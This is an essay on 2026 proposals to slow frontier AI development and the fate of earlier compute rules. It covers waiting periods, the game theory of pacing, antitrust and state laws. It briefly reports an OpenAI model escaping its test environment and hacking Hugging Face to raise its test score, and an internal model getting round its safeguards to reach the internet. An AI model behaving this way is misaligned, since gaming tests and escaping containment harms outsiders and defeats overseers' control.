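Households would gain if a rule slowed data centre construction. Croucher cites research from the Centre for Economic Policy Research which found that data centres raise electricity prices more for households than for businesses. People buying phones and computers might also pay less, since AI companies compete with them for chips. Other businesses could find it easier to borrow. An ECB blog post of August 2026 warned that the surge in borrowing by large technology companies could make it harder for the rest of the economy to get finance.

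Limits on AI computing power already have organised supporters. ControlAI and MIRI want them because they fear a catastrophe. Residents have protested against individual data centres, and several Democrats won seats in November after campaigning to restrain construction. These groups do not all want the same thing. Someone who objects to a nearby substation may not care about a training run in another state, and a data-centre moratorium would satisfy that person without limiting what developers do with the chips they already have.

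Some of the largest potential losers could also gain. If a rule stopped construction of new clusters but let existing ones keep running, computing power would become scarcer, and its current owners might be able to charge more for it.

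## Why AI companies are divided over a slowdown

In 2026 the heads of several companies that would lose heavily from a strict compute rule asked governments to help slow AI down. Others with similar sums at risk replied that the industry needed no new rules. AI companies had already invited regulation in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Nine days later Microsoft published a blueprint calling for licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them, which is close to a cluster licence.

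Their interest faded as actual rules came closer. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that set a compute threshold but required no licence. The governor later vetoed the bill. In May 2025 Altman told senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous". Anthropic also asked for fairly little, mainly laws that make developers publish their safety practices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed them.

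### What they asked for in 2026

On 4 June Anthropic gave conditional support to a pause and called for a way to verify one. This restricted nobody, because no government could check that others had stopped. The binding rules Amodei proposed in an essay that month applied to releasing models. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but companies could still train models of any size.

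On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI until people can no longer understand or control the result. A few days earlier, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to raise its test score. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to do so yet.

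By September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself to begin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on the 12th, he proposed three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Only the first step took effect immediately, and only at Anthropic. None of these steps would halt training. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weaker ones available then. He argues that an extra year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

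Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay, but they disagree about who should be in charge. Musk doubts that officials understand the technology well enough to approve a release, and suggests giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.

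Amodei was more definite in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. He asks Congress for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) summarises its five principles in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed private testers could block both releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside each company. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. No company could train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

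On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The education writer Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks this amounts to no limits at all. That is a little harsh, since a threshold backed by a real test could stop a model. But Altman and Brockman also write in their essay that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

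| Proposal | What it would restrict | What companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | Nothing until a pause can be verified | Train and release as before |
| Amodei, June | Release of models that fail outside tests | Train a model of any size and use it internally |
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Nothing yet | Train and release as before |
| Amodei, 12 September | The rate of progress, once companies and governments agree on a limit | Keep training while evaluators watch |
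| Amodei, 30 November | Training and release without matching safeguards, and early use of a new model to build the next | Add computing power and do research with older models |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Progress past a capability threshold without proof of safeguards | Keep building smarter AI below the threshold |

None of these proposals would cap compute or require permission to build a cluster. Amodei's November principles come closest to the strict designs, because a regulator that can block training has much the same power as one that can refuse a training licence. But Amodei does not intend a pause, and he still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

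### How much a waiting period would slow

Amodei suggests that the legal waiting period start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, with an agency free to lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During the wait, it can still use the new model for safety and security work and continue its other research with older models, so the resulting delay is shorter than the waiting period.

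Suppose a new model would let researchers work *r* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *W* days they do work that would have taken them *W/r* days with the new model, so the time lost is

*W* × (1 − 1/*r*).

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by just over two days and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If the model doubles the speed, the delays are seven days and 45 days. The evaluation group METR found in November that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Several generations of models probably contributed to that gain, so any single new model should have a smaller effect.

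The rule would matter more if AI began to design its successors unaided. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit AI to four generations a year, a 60-day wait to six and a 14-day wait to 26. The mathematician Häggström (2026) makes a similar calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He writes that if six more generations lead to an AI that nobody can stop, Anthropic's experiment gives humanity at most 84 extra days. By the formula above, even that figure is too high, because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

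A waiting period also would not limit the growth of computing power. A company could spend the 90 days training a larger model with methods it already had, so Nvidia would lose few orders. The rule's effect would also depend heavily on what counts as "significantly" more capable, because a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small enough steps.

### The objections

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes a coordinated slowdown. He argues that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, since it faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. On the day of the July letter, which Meta's own chief scientist had signed, he described his rivals' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Liability is a good incentive when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, but a much weaker one when a disaster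 costs more than the company is worth.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia would let the market restrain AI companies. He thinks a company should pace itself until it is confident of releasing something that customers will appreciate, and that "we don't need any new laws". Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but they had no chance to reject the model that attacked Hugging Face, because it was being tested internally and the victim was an outsider. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in opposing a slowdown, given how much it would lose from one.

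In October 2025, before any of the 2026 proposals, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, also blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella takes a middle position. He welcomes "deliberate pacing" and likes the idea of embedded evaluators, but says that "a handful of entities" must not control the process, which should include other countries, other companies and academics. Microsoft has reason to worry about a pact between the leading laboratories, because those laboratories could set the terms on which everyone else is allowed to catch up.

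Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made this complaint in July, saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. One speaker had resigned from the company over safety.

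### When pacing is stable

Whether a company can sensibly "just stop" depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose to pace or to race. If both pace, each earns 10. If only one races, it gains 2 by leading the market and the other loses 5. The loss is larger than the gain because a firm with huge spending commitments may not survive falling behind. Each firm that races also harms both firms, through accidents or a public backlash. The table shows the results when that harm is 3 and when it is 1. The figures are invented, and only their order matters.

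| Choices | Harm of 3 from each racing firm | Harm of 1 from each racing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| A races, B paces | A 9, B 2 | A 11, B 4 |
| A paces, B races | A 2, B 9 | A 4, B 11 |
| Both race | A 4, B 4 | A 8, B 8 |

When the harm is 3, A earns 10 by pacing and 9 by racing if B paces, but 2 by pacing and 4 by racing if B races. Each firm does best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to pace or for both to race. Before slowing down, each firm therefore needs assurance that the other will too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

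When the harm is 1, each firm earns more by racing, whatever the other does. A earns 11 instead of 10 if B paces, and 8 instead of 4 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 8, although both would have earned 10 by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise is not enough to solve it, so some outside authority has to punish the firm that races.

Amodei and Huang disagree partly about which column describes the industry. An executive who thinks racing could be disastrous for his own company can sincerely offer to slow down if others do, and still race in the meantime. An executive who expects little harm from racing will see the same offer as naive or a trick.

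Suppose a third firm, C, stays outside the deal and races as fast as the others could. With harm of 3, A and B earn only 2 each if they both pace, since they fall behind and suffer C's harm as well. If only A breaks the deal, A earns 4 and B earns −1. If both break it, each earns 1. Each firm therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paced. A single outsider has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The deal can survive if C is so far behind that the pacing firms lose no business to it, because each then earns 7 by pacing, while a firm that broke the deal would earn 6.

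Meta could stay outside a deal, since Zuckerberg has rejected coordination. Google's position is less clear. Hassabis supports pacing, but on 29 November Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Chinese developers would be outside any American deal, so the size of the American lead limits how long such a deal could last.

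Monitoring can help even when firms would otherwise gain by racing. Suppose the firms in the right-hand column face the same choice every month for a year, and each paces until it discovers that the other is racing. A firm that cheats gains 1 extra in each month before discovery and loses 2 in each month after it, so it comes out ahead only if it keeps the cheating secret for more than eight months. But if the firms expect the race to end in three months, more than two months of secrecy is enough. Amodei's embedded evaluators would shorten the time to discovery, which is probably a better argument for them than any safety advice they might give.

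### Antitrust law

American antitrust law also makes it risky for competitors to assure each other that they will slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts generally treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A promise to delay better models could look like such a deal. Public safety may not excuse it, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe.

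Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI could start on safety without waiting for a law or an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, because a company may delay its own model whenever it likes, and courts protect competitors that jointly lobby for a law. The antitrust risk arises when two companies promise each other to wait, which is what a stag hunt requires.

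On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the suit alleges the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not prove one. But antitrust defendants who lose must pay triple damages, so even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing dates for a slowdown.

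Some opponents of an exemption distrust the industry. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse". In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on the issue. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies would then know which talks the government would tolerate, but the guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' suit.

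There are two other ways around the antitrust problem. The first is the Defense Production Act, which already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but using it for a slowdown would require an administration that wanted one. The second is a new law that makes every company wait, so that companies don't need to agree with one another. This may be one reason Amodei concentrated on coordination in September and on legislation in November.

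### Is it regulatory capture?

The political communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals help Anthropic. The company already does the testing that it wants the government to impose on its rivals. Karpf also expects the evaluators to fail. If they earn a fifth of what the company's employees at the next desk earn, he writes, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal authority. Karpf thinks evaluators without it would end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Sacks makes a similar charge, though he distrusts government regulation much more than Karpf does.

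Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit this theory well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects companies that comply from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. His plan would also exempt small developers. The waiting period would hurt the leader most, because a company has more to gain from using its newest model early if that model is better than its rivals'. Anthropic was arguably the leader when Amodei proposed the waiting period.

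Other parts of Amodei's proposals fit the charge better. He also wants tighter export controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors. A small developer would lose its exemption as it approached the frontier, and would then need the evaluators, security and tests that Anthropic had already paid for. Nadella's worry about a handful of companies is most justified here.

The companies' conduct is mixed as well. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to follow. The White House accord of September recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The evaluators serve a real purpose, since METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, an unflattering result for a company that says it wants to slow down. But Karpf cites another critic, SE Gyges, who observes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

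Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted the delay. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models, but only after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

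OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices about selling shares to the public. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out a sale in 2026, citing the work still needed on safety and with governments. The delay spares OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it does not slow the training of models, and the company may also have had financial reasons for it. Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November. Karpf had already taken its plans as a sign that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". The sale gave Anthropic money for its computing contracts, but it also brought in public investors who will judge the company every quarter.

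Both companies also released stronger models that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the average rate since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score by 17 November. Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

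One would expect companies in a stag hunt that do not yet trust each other to act this way, taking small steps alone and asking for a law that binds everyone. But companies trying to capture a regulator might do much the same. A longer delay would be better evidence, because it would cost more. Investors do not seem to have thought the six-week delay cost Anthropic much. Its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

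## What became of earlier compute rules

Between September 2023 and July 2026, American and European authorities proposed or adopted eight prominent rules for developers of the most capable AI models. Most of the rules included a compute threshold. Four are now law. Of the other four, one never became a bill, a governor vetoed one, and the Trump administration withdrew two.

### Washington's first attempts

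In September 2023 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a short framework for an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The framework had no compute threshold. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing at a hearing a few days later. IBM opposed it, arguing that licences would burden small and open-source developers and entrench the largest companies. The senators never turned the framework into a licensing bill. In 2025 they introduced a narrower bill that would require models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to go through a federal testing programme before release, but Congress has not passed it.

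President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required much less. A developer training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the run, its security measures and the results of its safety tests, but did not need approval. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, and critics said he was misusing a law meant for emergencies. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, complained that red tape would keep out newcomers. The leading developers had already promised the White House similar testing and mostly accepted the order. The Commerce Department was still working on a rule to make the reports quarterly when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

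### The European threshold

The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP came out of a dispute among its members. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of general-purpose models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha feared that binding duties would stop them from catching up with American rivals. Under the compromise, the heaviest duties apply only above the threshold, which few European models had reached. A developer above it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not need a licence.

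In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect that August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta declined. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. The maximum would be about $2 billion for a company whose sales stayed at Anthropic's latest quarterly rate for a year.

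### California's veto and second attempt

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because he thought smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of compute to train. Developers would have had to file safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the attorney general could have sued those who failed to do so (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough compute to train such a model. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules. Meta, which publishes its models' weights, objected to liability for what other people did with them. After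 the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI's release of o1 that same month supported Newsom's argument. The model improves its answers by using more compute on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that its small version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They add that two states with the same threshold might count training compute differently, for example if only one includes failed runs that engineers restart. They would rather regulate companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever the size of their models.

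The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, followed it with SB 53, which dropped the duty of care. Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on each model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million, according to a comparison of state laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Business groups still objected to separate rules in each state, but Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

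### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the nearest thing yet to a worldwide licence for large clusters. The rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required a licence or a specific exemption to export advanced AI chips to any country. It would have required the same for exporting the weights (the trained numbers) of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

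The amount of compute a buyer could get depended on where its ultimate parent company was headquartered, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other countries remained under a near-total embargo. Companies from elsewhere, including India, Israel, Singapore and much of the European Union, faced quotas.

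The department set the quotas in units of processing performance, in which one H100 counts for about 15,800. A company in a quota country could import 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The department would normally license further sales until the country as a whole had received 790 million units, or about 50,000 H100s, over 2025 to 2027, and refuse them after that.

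A country that put all 50,000 chips into one cluster and ran them at 35% of peak speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 67 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 11 months, which is longer than Epoch AI considers worthwhile.

Data-centre operators could exceed these quotas by obtaining a special authorisation. An American operator had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 25% outside the allied countries and 7% in any one quota country. With a million H100s, it could have installed at most 70,000 in India. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such location limits in American export law. Operators from quota countries, which made up most of the world, could apply too. Their ceilings rose each year, but the department set them about 12 months behind the cluster size that it expected frontier training to need.

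The rule left American developers free to build clusters of any size at home, so it would have done little to slow the companies that worry safety campaigners most. Its purpose was to keep frontier training in friendly countries and prevent China from doing it, including on rented computing power. It nevertheless included quotas, security inspections and checks on customers, which a stricter regime would also need.

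Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and argued that it would weaken American leadership without improving security. Oracle also criticised it. Microsoft, which had supported licences for the most capable models in 2023, warned that countries with quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's single market, because only ten of the 27 member states were on the list of trusted allies. Unusually, Anthropic supported the rule and even asked for a lower limit on sales that needed no licence.

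In January 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised clients to prepare for the rule. It expected enough of the rule to survive because many agencies had worked on it and the threat from China had not changed. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department promised a formal notice and a replacement later, according to a briefing by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, starting a Gulf tour that produced large chip deals. A fixed formula would have left him less to offer each government in return for concessions.

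### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors warned of conflicting state rules and damage to start-ups. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and the ban on dangerous releases was removed. An audit requirement was also removed after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

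Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which copies most of the Californian and New York template but also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. NetChoice and two other technology groups argued that this was premature because nobody had yet certified any auditors or agreed on how to audit an AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework in Search of a Governance System* (2026), a commentary by the software vendor Airia, reports that it passed by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026.

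The auditor will check only whether a company follows its own published safety plan, so the company can make the audit easier by promising less. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, a vague plan gives an auditor little to test, and some companies' plans say only that they "may" consult outside experts.

### The attempts to bar state laws

Business groups had meanwhile asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz promoted a version of it in the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* lists endorsements from the manufacturers' and retailers' associations, among others. Both associations represent many companies that use AI without developing it.

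Opposition within Cruz's own party defeated the provision. Hawley vowed to strip it from the bill, and Senator John Cornyn worried about its effect on a new Texas law. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that, with most of the 47 Democrats opposed, only a handful of Republicans had to defect. Cruz then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn on a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and people's likenesses. Blackburn backed out during the voting session, as Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

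By November, Republicans were again circulating similar language, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, but party leaders left it out. Hawley welcomed the omission but agreed that Congress should set one national standard, and suggested starting with a ban on chatbots for minors, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*.

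Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

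Even so, legal pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which had no compute threshold. The act regulated AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, so it affected employers and banks as well as developers. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law that relies on notices to the people affected.

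In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have combined federal safety duties with a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models, though not on laws about using them. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the ban a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) described the draft as the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws.

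Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override in their FRONTIER Act of July. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, but would still let them regulate how people use AI. The clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in the Senate on a bill that would also override state AI laws.

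By 19 November Trahan had moved further and wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Somebody would then have to decide whether a state law that differs from the federal one is stricter. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that none of the past year's main attempts to override state laws had become a statute. Democrats take control of the House in January.

### Four explanations

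The table lists the eight rules in the order they were proposed or adopted. The fourth column gives the costs each rule imposed, or would have imposed had it taken effect.

| Rule | Main requirement | Legal form | Who bore the cost | Position of affected firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Permission | Proposal for a statute | Developers, including small ones | Divided | Never became a licensing bill |
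| Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Disclosure | Executive order | A few developers | Developers mostly accepted it, trade groups objected | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act threshold, 2024 | Disclosure, tests and risk reduction | Statute | A few developers | Divided | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, a duty of care and liability | Bill | A few developers, some cloud companies | Divided, with most large developers against | Newsom vetoed it |
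| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Permission | Agency rule | Chipmakers, cloud companies and buyers in most countries | Mostly against, Anthropic in favour | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Disclosure | Statute | A few developers | Divided | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Disclosure | Statute | A few developers | Divided | Legislators weakened it; takes effect in January 2027 |
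| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Disclosure and an audit | Statute | A few developers | Divided, with Anthropic and OpenAI in favour | Takes effect from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

Both rules that required permission failed, compared with two of the six that did not require it. Legislators also moved away from requiring permission when a bill was at risk of failing. Wiener dropped the duty of care, and New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models. But limiting a rule to disclosure was probably not enough to protect it, since Biden's order required little more than disclosure and Trump revoked it within hours of his inauguration.

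Of the six rules that governments adopted, all four statutes survive and both executive measures are gone. Trump's struggle to override state laws shows how much harder it is to remove a statute than to withdraw an order. But legal form does not explain which proposals were adopted. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a statute and never got one, and Newsom vetoed a bill after the legislature had passed it. Statutes can also be weakened, as Colorado's rewrite shows.

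All four surviving rules put their costs on a few rich developers, while the Diffusion Rule and Colorado's act spread theirs much more widely. Olson's theory would suggest the opposite, since a few large companies can organise most easily. The American laws probably survived because they cost these companies almost nothing. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $128,000 a minute, enough to cover the maximum Californian fine in less than eight minutes. The laws also exempted smaller companies, so opponents could not call on the businesses that would have drawn the most sympathy. None of the surviving rules tests Olson's theory properly, as a rule that threatened tens of billions of dollars would.

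Companies were divided in nearly every case, including over SB 1047, so division alone doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. Which companies are on each side seems to matter more. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but endorsed Illinois's SB 315, and calls the spread of matching state laws "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Its support probably made the Illinois law easier to pass. But OpenAI may have endorsed the law because it was mild, and the mildness may also explain why it passed. In the Senate, divisions among Republicans defeated the moratorium despite support from a broad business coalition. A compute rule might therefore need a split in the governing party more than a split in the industry.

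### What this implies for a licence, a cap and a pause

A president could impose some kinds of licence under existing powers, but a lasting licence needs a statute, which should have a better chance of passing if it covers only a few very large developers. ControlAI's training licence is closer to that narrow scope than its compute licence, which would start at about 100 H100s. The Diffusion Rule let companies in quota countries import 17 times that number each year without a licence, and several industries and many governments still opposed it.

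Legislators might also reach licensing, caps or pauses in steps. California required disclosure in 2025, Illinois added audits in 2026, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Each step creates staff, records and methods that the next one needs. But the steps may not continue, and New York weakened its law before it took effect.

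To keep working, a cap must be lowered as algorithms improve. But the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, and Gibson Dunn expected the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights to rise too. Raising the threshold makes sense for a disclosure rule, because it avoids burdening ever more companies. No legislature in these cases has accepted a threshold that automatically becomes stricter. So even if a cap passed easily because it was above today's largest training runs, a later attempt to lower it might fail.

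A pause would have almost all the features associated with failure in earlier rules. It would prohibit work that companies now do without permission, its costs would reach far beyond developers, and it could unite an industry that disagrees over disclosure. The closest case, the Diffusion Rule, was dropped before anyone had to comply, even though it would have barely affected frontier training in the United States. An emergency order could still start a pause, but keeping it in place for years would require an act of Congress, and Congress has not yet passed a compute rule.

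### Reasons for caution

Eight cases are too few to support much confidence. If four of the eight had failed by chance, both permission rules would have been among them about 21% of the time. The evidence on legal form looks stronger. If two of the six adopted rules had failed by chance, they would have been the two executive measures only once in 15 times.

Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because the cases are not independent. The three state laws share one template, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as closely following the other two. Both executive measures fell after the same election. If the state laws count as one case and the executive measures as another, only three adopted rules remain, and chance would produce the same pattern one time in three. The explanations also overlap. The Diffusion Rule required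 permission, had no statute of its own and imposed costs on many parties, so its failure cannot show which mattered most.

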